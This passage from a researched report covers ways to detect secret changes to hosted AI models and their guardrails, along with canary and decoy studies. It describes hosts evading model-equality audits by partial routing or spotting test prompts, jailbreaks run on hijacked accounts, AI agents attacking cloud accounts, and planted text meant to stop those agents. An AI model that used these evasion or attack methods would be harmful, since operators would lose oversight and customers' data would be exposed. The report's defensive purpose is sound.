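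One test used a traffic-sign classifier that an attacker had altered to misread only stop signs. Two ordinary pictures revealed the alteration 10.6% of the time, while two sensitive ones almost always did. In a face-recognition model with a hidden trigger, three sensitive pictures revealed the alteration every time, even though none needed to contain the trigger. A later version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports that using fewer than ten pictures detected every attack more than 99.95% of the time, with no false positives.

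That last result depends on the classifier giving exactly the same output each time, which hosted language models don't do. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared hosted copies of two open models with their own copies on 100 questions. Even with random word choice turned off, the outputs never matched exactly. The method also requires a copy of the original weights, which the furniture shop doesn't have if it rents a closed model.

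The shop can still apply the principle to its safety filter, and its test set should include borderline requests. If someone raises the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, a request with a danger score of 0.6 is blocked before the change and allowed after it. A request that scores 0.999 is blocked at both thresholds, so it can't expose the change. However, a harmless update to the filter may also change whether some borderline requests are blocked.

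### Comparing two collections of replies

Instead of matching each reply to a recorded one, an operator can ask whether two collections of replies could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, begin with the hypothesis that the reference model's replies and the hosted model's replies follow the same probability distribution. They measure the gap between the two with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

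MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

E means an average, *y* and *y′* are reference replies to a prompt, and *z* and *z′* are the hosted model's replies to the same prompt. The function *k* counts the positions where two replies have the same token. For example, "We accept returns within 30 days" and "We accept returns within 14 days" match at five of six positions if each word is one token.

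Suppose each reply is 50 tokens long, and two reference replies match at 30 positions on average, two hosted replies match at 32, and a reference reply and a hosted reply match at 25. The MMD is 30 + 32 − (2 × 25) = 12. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

To find out whether an MMD of 12 is too large to be chance, software can divide all the replies into two new groups at random and calculate the MMD again. If it does this 1,000 times and only eight of the results are 12 or more, the *p*-value is 0.008. An operator who accepts a 1% false positive rate would conclude that the model had changed.

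Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. At a 5% false positive rate, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models they had compressed or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This held even when the examples were code and the test prompts were extracts from Wikipedia, so an operator doesn't always need to guess which subject a change concerns.

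They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more from the official model than an entirely different model would. The test didn't establish why. A host may compress a model to save money or set up the software wrongly, and neither is an attack on the model's guardrails.

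*DiFR* (2025) summarises a later method for operators who have their own copy of the model. They draw one reply from the host and typically 100 from their own copy, then check how the host's choices rank among the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

### When the host wants to pass the test

Cai and colleagues examined what happens when a host charges for one model, supplies a cheaper one and tries to hide the swap. Most of the tests they tried failed to detect a compressed version of the promised model. Classifiers trained to distinguish the two models' text were correct about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores also barely differed. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the full Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and the compressed version 77.8%. Asking the model for its name revealed at best its family and developer, and a host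 could often change the answer by adding a false name to the system prompt.

The two-sample test also did worse than Gao and colleagues' median suggests. On smaller models, its detection rate stayed below 20%. It did better on larger models, but a host could defeat it by sending only some requests to the substitute. When a host sent 20% of requests to the substitute, the test flagged it about as often as it would an honest host.

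Mixed routing also increases the number of prompts needed. If the host sends one request in five to an altered model that changes 2% of responses, only 0.4% of all responses change. Even with no natural variation, the shop would need 748 prompts, instead of the 149 calculated earlier, for a 95% chance of seeing a changed response. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem for relays, which are companies that pass customers' requests on to a model. Its method, tested on 16 models, estimates the share of replies that came from a substitute.

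A host can also recognise the test prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a host that keeps a list of well-known benchmark questions, answers those with the genuine model and sends everything else to the cheap one. The shop therefore needs to write its own prompts and keep them private.

### Tracking the probabilities of one word

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gets more information from each test by recording the probabilities behind the model's first word instead of the word itself. Every hour, software sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The service returns that token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates, usually between five and 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the software averages them over many requests and compares two periods:

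*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾|

Here *n* is the number of candidate tokens and *āᵢ* is the average log probability of token *i* in each period. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.7, −1.5 and −2.3 to −0.9, −1.4 and −2.6, then *S* = (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Shuffling the samples, as in the two-sample test, shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate an altered model as more different from the original than a second sample of the original. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of algebra questions 0.878 and the two-sample test 0.670. The first two scores are too close to establish which method is better overall. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14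 a year with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the two-sample test.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders don't know how many of the 37 changes were real or whether any affected a guardrail.

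The paper cites the edits to Grok's prompt as a reason for monitoring and lists system prompts among the things its method is meant to check for changes, but its controlled tests altered only weights. An edited system prompt would probably shift the probabilities too, since the model reads the prompt before the "x", provided that the shop sends its test through the chatbot and not straight to the provider. Few operators can use the method, because it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them.

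### Measuring changes in safety behaviour

The tests above can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. Kaplan measured safety behaviour directly in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the models questions to test whether they would seek more resources or influence than a task required, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. Another language model classified the replies.

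Kaplan first compared each model with itself to see how much the results varied by chance. From this variation he calculated the smallest change that his test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures the chance variation in a comparison, and it halves when the number of questions quadruples. With 30 questions about seeking resources, each in six wordings, the test could at best detect a change of about three percentage points in Qwen. With 35 harmful requests, it could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. If 35 requests can detect a change of 14.7 points, the middle figure, then detecting a five-point fall in refusals would take about 300 requests, and a two-point fall about 1,900. The shop's 600 prompts would be too few to detect a two-point fall if its chatbot's refusals varied as much as those in Kaplan's test.

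The results also depended heavily on whether Qwen reasoned before answering, which operators can switch off to save time and money. The table shows how far Qwen's share of acceptable answers about seeking resources fell below that of a version Kaplan had fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on (percentage points) | Fall with reasoning off (percentage points) |
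|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model would have passed a test with reasoning on, even though it behaved very differently with reasoning off. Refusals followed the same pattern. Scores from a second scorer, which graded replies to harmful requests from 1 to 7, showed no difference with reasoning on but fell by 1.43 with it off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid most of the change at this share. The shop should run its test prompts with reasoning both on and off. A change that appears only with reasoning off may not affect customers now, but it would if somebody turned reasoning off.

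In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into a single score, which didn't change even though two of the seven clearly had. An operator can avoid this by scoring each guardrail separately, but this raises the number of false alarms. If the operator tests 20 guardrails and each test has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

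Of these studies, Kaplan's comes closest to testing for altered guardrails, because he deliberately weakened safety behaviour and measured whether questions could reveal it. But he changed only the weights of two small models, and no attacker was trying to hide the change. None of the studies measures how often test prompts reveal a secretly edited system prompt or a raised filter threshold in a working chatbot. The furniture shop could measure this on a private copy of its chatbot by deleting a rule or raising the threshold, then counting how many test prompts reveal the change.

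### Changes that the prompts don't reach

The estimate of 149 prompts assumes that the altered responses are scattered across all subjects. If they all concern one supplier's tables and no test prompt mentions that supplier, 600 prompts are no more likely to detect the change than one. The instruction somebody added to Grok's prompt in February 2025 was similarly narrow.

Hidden triggers are harder still to detect, because the operator doesn't know what they are and a nightly test would almost never contain one. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* avoids this problem by putting its test questions inside the suspect prompt. A model could answer those questions correctly and still misbehave elsewhere in the reply, so the method also checks the meaning of the whole reply. Methods that react to changed weights need no trigger, as the face-recognition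 test showed, but they would miss a rule that somebody adds to a system prompt, because that doesn't change any weights.

The prompts become harder to keep secret the longer the operator uses them, because a host can notice questions that arrive every night. *RADE* recommends using fresh prompts alongside the permanent set, but a fresh prompt has no recorded normal response. The operator has to get one from a trusted copy of the model or from the live system, which somebody may already have altered. The prompts that guardrails must block are probably the hardest to disguise. Two language models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, and the harmful requests scored highest.

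Legitimate updates can also cause false alarms. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a malicious change from a harmless one, and neither can the two-sample test or log probability tracking. Moving a model to another server may be enough to change the result, since Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to three points between servers. Testing safety behaviour doesn't show whether a change was malicious either, because legitimate changes can weaken guardrails. After Kaplan fine-tuned Llama on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. With reasoning off, Qwen's fell by 31 points.

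The shop can avoid false alarms from its own releases by recording new normal responses after each one. But if somebody slips an unauthorised edit into a release, the software will record the altered responses as normal. Staff therefore need to compare the new responses with the old ones before accepting them, and to keep the old record. The shop can't time new recordings to a provider's updates if the provider doesn't announce them.

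## What have decoys caught on live AI services?

Each seeded prompt carries a secret that a thief may try to use, so it can expose a host that test prompts miss, one that reads the furniture shop's requests and then answers them normally. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports what happened when the security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer, sent nearly two million seeded prompts to commercial AI services between July and November 2026. Other researchers have put fake AI servers and fake keys on the internet and waited for strangers to find them.

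### One secret for each request

The shop might send its requests to a router, a company that passes each one to the cheapest or most suitable provider. The router may choose a reseller, which passes the request on again. Every company along the way can read the text, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains.

Dragos planted secrets in its prompts, including private web addresses, passwords for remote computers, names of code repositories, and working keys to empty cloud accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It sent each secret once, to one provider.

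The researchers then needed a record of the request each secret went into, the route it took and the privacy setting used. When somebody logged in with a key, the researchers could look up the request that had contained it. The key existed nowhere else, so either a company on that route or someone who had broken into one must have read the prompt.

This identifies a route, which may include several companies. To narrow down the source of a leak, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's report. If thieves use keys sent through reseller A but never those sent through reseller B, and the same provider runs the model for both, the leak is probably at A.

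Customers often can't tell which companies are on a route. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* says Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes by studying nested error messages and watching which machines fetched images. Hundreds of the routes included a system the researchers couldn't identify.

The method detects the use of a secret, so it would miss a thief who copied prompts but never used the secrets in them, however many prompts Dragos sent. If a thief tries only some of the keys, the chance of detection depends on the number of prompts, as it does with test prompts. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be 1,000 per route, which would almost certainly expose a thief who tried one key in 100 but would miss one who tried one in 10,000 about 90% of the time. The number of leaks the method found is therefore a minimum.

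The furniture shop could run the same test on the few routes it uses. For a 95% chance of exposing a thief who tries one key in 100, it would need to send 299 seeded prompts through each route.

### Who used the secrets

Dragos found signs of a break-in at three or more providers. The earliest began in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. In the worst case, in the second half of October, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys and tried some within hours. They checked what the accounts held in storage, searched for more passwords, and tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock and set up their own access. Altogether, attackers used the planted keys for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. Under30CEO reports that none of the three providers knew of the problem until Dragos told them.

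An innocent explanation is unlikely, because a security service might test whether a leaked key still works but wouldn't try to give itself a permanent login.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before the model ran, so they would not have appeared in finished conversations. Moore infers that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. The attackers could also have taken the keys from an error log that kept the text of rejected requests, so this evidence isn't conclusive by itself.

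Copying on arrival would also explain how attackers stole prompts marked "Zero Data Retention" from two of the providers. That setting means a provider doesn't routinely store a request after processing it, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying the request before then. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied real customers' prompts too, because these passed through the same systems as the bait.

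Other leaks didn't require a break-in. Some low-priced resellers logged every prompt, and somebody later used the credentials those prompts contained. Moore's comparison of routes links these leaks to particular resellers, but it can't show whether the credentials were used by a reseller's own staff or by someone else who had obtained the logs.

The privacy settings also failed where there was no sign of theft. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret web addresses from more than half the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that resold the laboratory's models.

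An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software often opens links automatically. Hackaday reports that MiniMax, a Chinese model provider, said an "automated security system" had logged and opened addresses in forwarded prompts, including prompts marked for zero retention, and that it had turned this function off. If so, many of the visits involved no human reader, but the system still logged text from prompts whose senders had asked for no retention.

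People seem to have seen some of the links. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one that somebody in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that was later opened on several other devices. Cybernews reports that a link also appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

### OpenRouter's response

The gateway OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. After its own investigations, OpenRouter removed three providers. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some because the researchers had flagged the provider and others as a precaution, and notified customers who might have been affected. An endpoint must now pass a check before it regains the label, and OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep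 testing providers.

The identities of the three providers are unconfirmed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which credits the news site BleepingComputer, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine agrees that these companies published disclosures but says that nothing links them to the removals. OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. OpenRouter's announcement includes a running list of providers' disclosures, which some reporters may have mistaken for a list of the companies it removed.

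ENTER.CO describes what the three companies disclosed:

| Provider | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a login on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts | The prompts dated from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model and took application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
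| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily for security testing after an incident at a third party.

These disclosures support Dragos's account because the companies admit to the kinds of failures Dragos had inferred from the outside. The intrusion at Phala happened in the same two weeks as the largest theft of keys, but that doesn't prove they were the same event. Novita's error shows how a prompt sent to one company can reach a Chinese laboratory without an attacker.

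### Reading a guardrail in transit

Every request to the provider includes the chatbot's system prompt. Anyone who copied requests at these providers could therefore read any guardrails the operators had written in the prompt, without probing the chatbot. An operator who searched the replies for a canary token would not have detected the theft, because the thief copied the request and the reply was normal.

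The furniture shop could cover both kinds of leak by using a unique web address as the canary token in its system prompt. It could still search replies for the token, and its web server would record a visit if someone copied the prompt in transit and opened the address. Network Security Magazine advises companies to strip anything in a known key format from their requests before sending them. This common precaution can also remove decoys that look like passwords, so a shop that follows it has to exempt its own fake keys.

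The study doesn't show that anyone changed a system prompt, a safety filter or a model. The intruders searched for credentials and showed no sign of wanting to alter chatbots. Dragos's method would probably have missed an alteration anyway. For example, a host could delete the shop's refund limit from each request without setting off an alarm, as long as it ignored the planted key.

In another study, Coin Insider reports, researchers tested 28 paid routers, bought through online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Seventeen routers used AWS canary credentials that the researchers had sent through them. All 17 were free, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into what passed through them.

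The canary credentials could reveal only the first kind of misconduct. Malicious code instead shows up in what the customer receives, and some routers hid it from casual checks. In one case, the changes began only after 50 normal requests, so a shorter test would have missed them. In another, they appeared only in sessions where an AI agent ran commands without asking its user for approval.

These routers attacked the customer's agent rather than the operator's guardrails, but a company that can insert code into a response could also delete a sentence from a system prompt. According to Coin Insider, the researchers found no mechanism in use that cryptographically links the provider's response to what the customer receives. Without one, the shop has to rely on test prompts.

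The same researchers set up deliberately vulnerable routers as decoys. Cybersecurity Help's *AI agents targeted via router flaws that enable code injection* says these attracted thousands of attack attempts. A router is a risk even if its owner is honest, because outsiders may take it over.

### What strangers wanted from decoy servers

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning with decoy machines, has recorded strangers looking for AI models they could reach without a login. FIR Risk's *INTEL-3* (2026) reports more than 91,000 sessions in two campaigns. One campaign exploited a type of flaw that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and the other surveyed large numbers of AI endpoints. The security blog mbgsec quotes GreyNoise's count of 80,469 sessions in the eleven days from 28 December 2025, or about 7,300 a day. Those visitors were looking for misconfigured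 proxies, which are servers that pass requests on to a model. The number of people involved may be small, since a single program can open thousands of sessions.

The visitors' messages were harmless. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found that question repeatedly in honeypot logs kept by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer network that monitors attacks. The visitors were using it as a test prompt to check for a working model. Stevens concluded that they mainly wanted to use open models, not necessarily to break into anything. mbgsec points out that another of their questions distinguishes the most capable models from weaker ones, which is useful to a thief because capable models cost more to run. Using a stolen model also hides the user's identity and means somebody else pays.

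The question was suspicious only because it went to a decoy. But these visitors were probing for access, and their visits show little about whether they would go on to test a model's guardrails.

Other visitors look for keys. The Internet Storm Center has recorded searches for the files where AI agents and coding assistants keep their credentials, with one group of searches starting on 10 March 2026. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how two researchers put fake AWS keys in such files on their own decoy machines. Over six days from 29 August, six computers rented from Google's cloud took 53 keys. The thief's script made its requests look as if they came from dozens or hundreds of different visitors, including the web crawlers of well-known AI companies.

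Within ten seconds of each theft, the script tried the keys on the cheapest text-generating model in Bedrock. The alert was therefore almost immediate, but the script would have been using a real key from the same file before anyone could read the alert. An organization that plants a fake key next to its real ones needs software that can automatically disable the real ones.

In an earlier experiment on such thieves, the security company Permiso opened a Bedrock account in 2024, turned on full logging and deliberately left its key in a public file on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the first attempts to use the key came within minutes. Heavy use began about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

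Nearly all the prompts were sexual role-play with invented characters, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. Permiso concluded that someone was running a commercial chatbot on the stolen account and using jailbreaks to get past the models' content filters. The decoy recorded the prompts people used to defeat the guardrails. The hijacked organisations that Krebs on Security described had no such record.

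Permiso collected this record by letting the abuse continue on a real model. Amazon objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice to create the scenario. The experiment also provides little evidence about people who test guardrails through a company's public chatbot, because the users Permiso recorded had taken over an account and could write the system prompt themselves.

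Several companies sell such decoys. The fake keys in the 2026 experiment came from Tracebit's free edition and worked as intended against one thief's script, but we can't tell from the experiment how many other intruders ignored them. Acalvio launched its product, Deception Guardrails, in July 2026. Before relying on any such product, an operator should find out from someone other than the seller what share of test attacks touched a decoy and how many alerts ordinary use produced.

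## Do decoys work on attackers who expect them?

The intruders who tried Dragos's planted keys apparently didn't suspect a trap. As more companies plant decoys, more attackers will expect them and may try to avoid them. Most of the evidence on such attackers comes from experiments with computer networks, not chatbots. It is still relevant to guardrails, because anyone who takes over the furniture shop's cloud account can rewrite the chatbot's system prompt and switch off its filters.

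### Professional testers who had been warned

The largest experiment with people involved more than 130 red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the experiment's design. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the participants.

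Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked real when scanned but resisted every attempt to break in. The organisers told some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network. They randomly assigned participants to the four groups.

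| Group | Participants | Successful break-ins reported, average | Detected attempts to use one well-known Windows flaw on real computers, average | Participants who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Participants who faced decoys and knew about the deception made the least progress on all three measures. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys work even on attackers who know about them, and may work better on them than on attackers who don't.

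The first half of that conclusion has more support than the second. Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer break-ins than those who didn't. But for the Windows flaw, the significant difference was between participants who had both decoys and a warning and those who had neither, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

Comparing the two decoy groups directly gives mixed results. Warned participants targeted more decoys, 3.4 on average compared with 1.7, and touched their first one after 12 minutes instead of 21. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the extra attention to decoys as wasted effort and the smaller number who tried to log in as slower progress, so they count both as support for their hypothesis. The difference in logins could equally mean that warned participants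 became warier before taking a serious step. The researchers also tested many measures and omitted the non-significant results for lack of space, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance.

For an operator who mainly wants an alarm, it matters more that all 60 participants who faced decoys set off an alert before they reported breaking into a real computer, whether or not they had been warned. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. However, half the computers on this network were decoys, and an intruder is much less likely to stumble on a single fake login in the furniture shop's account.

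The warning had no statistically significant effect on participants whose network contained no decoys, although some of them blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that participant also mistook several real computers for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

The wording of a warning may change how people react to it. These participants heard only that there might be deception, and some of them hurried to find it. Participants in an earlier pilot study, who were told specifically to expect decoy systems, began more slowly.

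Decoys could be less effective against real intruders, who can take weeks and have more reason than these participants to be careful because they risk arrest. But the study used the simplest kind of decoy, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more realistic ones to work better.

### Trials in British organisations

The NCSC has tested decoys outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that its pilot involved 121 British organisations and 14 companies that supply deception products. According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, the results so far have been positive, but the NCSC warns that decoys could create a false sense of security.

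The trials also found that organisations struggle to measure what decoys achieve. The NCSC says that without data and context, a decoy produces noise instead of insight. This limits what a positive trial can prove, because intruders who recognise the decoys and avoid them don't trigger the alerts that an organisation counts. If attackers learn to expect decoys, alerts may fall without any fall in break-ins.

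Suppliers use terms inconsistently, which makes it hard for a buyer to know what a product does. An operator comparing two products should ask what event raises an alert in each.

### AI agents that had been warned

An AI agent can explore a cloud account much faster than a person and without fatigue. The most detailed tests of decoys against such agents come from Tracebit, whose fake keys caught the thief's script in 2026.

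In Tracebit's first benchmark, ten leading models made 951 attacks on a test AWS account. In 95.9% of the cases where a model compromised the account, a canary had already raised an alarm. In *Context bombs*, Tracebit's co-founder Cox (2026) puts the warning time at about eight minutes and considers this uncomfortably short, because staff have to notice the alert, understand it and contain the attack while the agent carries on.

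Tracebit also told the agents that they might face deception, and the share of attacks that fully compromised the account fell from 20% to 3%. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) says that nothing else about the environment changed, and suggests the share fell because a suspicious agent has to slow down and question everything it finds.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A warned agent might also give up early, or treat the warning as an instruction to be cautious. The warning was also part of the agent's instructions, which a real attacker would write, so Cox accepts that defenders can't use the warning directly.

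Tracebit sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in all these results. It has described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like it, since they might learn to avoid its product. Tracebit also designed the test account, planted the decoys, ran the agents and scored the results, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than another test by Tracebit.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of ARTEX, an AI attack framework that Tracebit didn't build and that other people have begun to copy and modify. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. This suggests that new attack software won't avoid decoys merely because it is new, but it doesn't show how software built to avoid them would behave.

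### A decoy that stops the attacking model

Defenders couldn't put a warning in the prompt, so Tracebit planted a canary in the account with a short text meant to set off the attacking model's own guardrails. An agent that reads the text may refuse to continue, or the company that hosts the model may cut it off. Reading the canary also alerts the defender.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models. Each agent received a low-level login to an AWS account of about 300 resources, with ten deliberate weaknesses it could exploit. The account contained no decoys in some runs and was identical in the others except for one fake secret that held the text. The agents had no warning.

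| Result | Runs without decoys | Runs with the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent gained full access and a way to return | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one of the ten attacks | 91% | 15% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, one of the two strongest attackers in the test, gained full administrator access in 93% of the runs without decoys and in none of the runs with the text. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model made about 15 attempts in each condition. No successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%, so the text greatly reduced Opus's success but may not stop it every time.

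The comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary canary would also have slowed the agents, because the runs without the text had no canary. Tracebit's later tests suggest it would have made little difference. In those tests, the account always contained ordinary canaries, and agents facing no other obstacle reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs.

Tracebit tested many candidate texts on agents in a smaller simulated account and discarded most of them. This favours texts that work on the models it tested. Models from different companies also responded to different subjects, so an operator who doesn't know which model an attacker uses would need several texts. A text that stops an attacker's agent might also stop the furniture shop's own agent if the shop uses the same model to manage its cloud account.

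An attacker could also use a model whose safeguards have been removed. The July tests didn't include any such models, but in September Tracebit tested one, a modified version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports a new text that stopped both the modified model and the original without relying on a safety refusal. Over 82 attacks, modified versions gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs and the original in 20.5%, consistent with one success in 43 runs and eight in 39.

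Removing the safeguards seems to have made this model a worse attacker, perhaps by damaging other abilities. Even the original was much weaker than Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't show how well the planted text would work on a strong model whose safeguards were removed with less damage.

### False information about the decoys

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a larger test of seven models in 773 runs. The test used nine traps meant to waste an agent's time or turn it away from real targets, rather than texts that provoke a refusal. Each agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit tested the traps one at a time and then all together, with about ten runs per model for each arrangement of traps. It excluded runs in which a model refused the task or its provider blocked it, so those runs don't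 inflate the results.

With all nine traps in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, but results varied widely by model. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, never succeeded against the traps, though they had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs in total when there were only ordinary canaries. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs with the traps.

The traps slowed Astra down. With them, its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of nine, cost $21.77 in model use instead of $5.55, and reached 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. The delay would give staff more time to respond to an alert, but Tracebit considers stopping an attacker more valuable than delaying one, since some attackers have plenty of time and money.

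Tracebit warned attacking agents about decoys by planting a fake security report where they would read it. The report described real targets as canaries. For the four weaker models, this alone reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

But Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* notes that one attacker, Astra, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. This may be because a lie about what is valuable helps anyone who recognizes it as false. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but an operator who plants false labels should consider what an attacker who doesn't believe them could learn from them.

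### Trapdoors in image classifiers

The agents and red teamers had hours to work out what was real, but an attacker who holds a copy of a defended system has much longer. In 2020, Shan and colleagues tested a decoy under those conditions in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. They planted it inside an image classifier, which assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels.

An attacker can often make an image classifier choose the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Software finds the change by making small adjustments to the pixels and keeping those that move the classifier towards the attacker's chosen label. Shan and colleagues gave this search an easy route to follow, which they called a trapdoor.

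To plant one, the defender chooses a faint pattern Δ and a label *t* to protect. The model then trains on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the pattern added, so as to make this total as small as possible:

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) + λ ℓ(*F*(*x* + Δ), *t*)

Here *F*(*x*) is the model's output for picture *x*, *y* is the correct label, and ℓ measures how far an output is from the label it should have. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The second trains it to output *t* whenever the pattern is present, and λ sets the weight of that term. Software that later searches for a small change that makes the model output *t* tends to find one that affects the model as the planted pattern does.

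The defender detects this by looking at the model's internal activity. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of values that the neurons in one inner layer produce for picture *x*. The average of *g*(*x* + Δ) over many pictures is the trapdoor's signature, *S*. For each new picture, software calculates how closely its activity points in the same direction as the signature:

similarity = (*g*(*x*) · *S*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*S*‖)

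The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if no neuron is active in both. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the signature is (3, 0, 4). A picture that produces (6, 1, 7) has a similarity of 0.99, and one that produces (1, 6, 2) has a similarity of 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the software flags only the first.

The defender sets the threshold by measuring clean pictures and deciding how many false alarms to accept. At a false positive rate of 5%, a trapdoor protecting a single label detected more than 90% of the standard attacks that Shan and colleagues tried. A 5% false positive rate would be too high for the furniture shop, which would get 50,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

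Shan and colleagues distinguished attackers who know that a model contains trapdoors from attackers who also know exactly what the trapdoors are, and expected the defence to be much stronger against the first group. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then reduced the detection rate of the basic version to zero, and Shan and colleagues revised the defence in response.

### Knowing that decoys exist and knowing which they are

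These cases differ in whether the attacker could identify the decoys. The warned red teamers knew there might be decoys but, with one partial exception, couldn't pick them out, and the decoys still worked. An attacker who can reliably identify decoys can avoid them.

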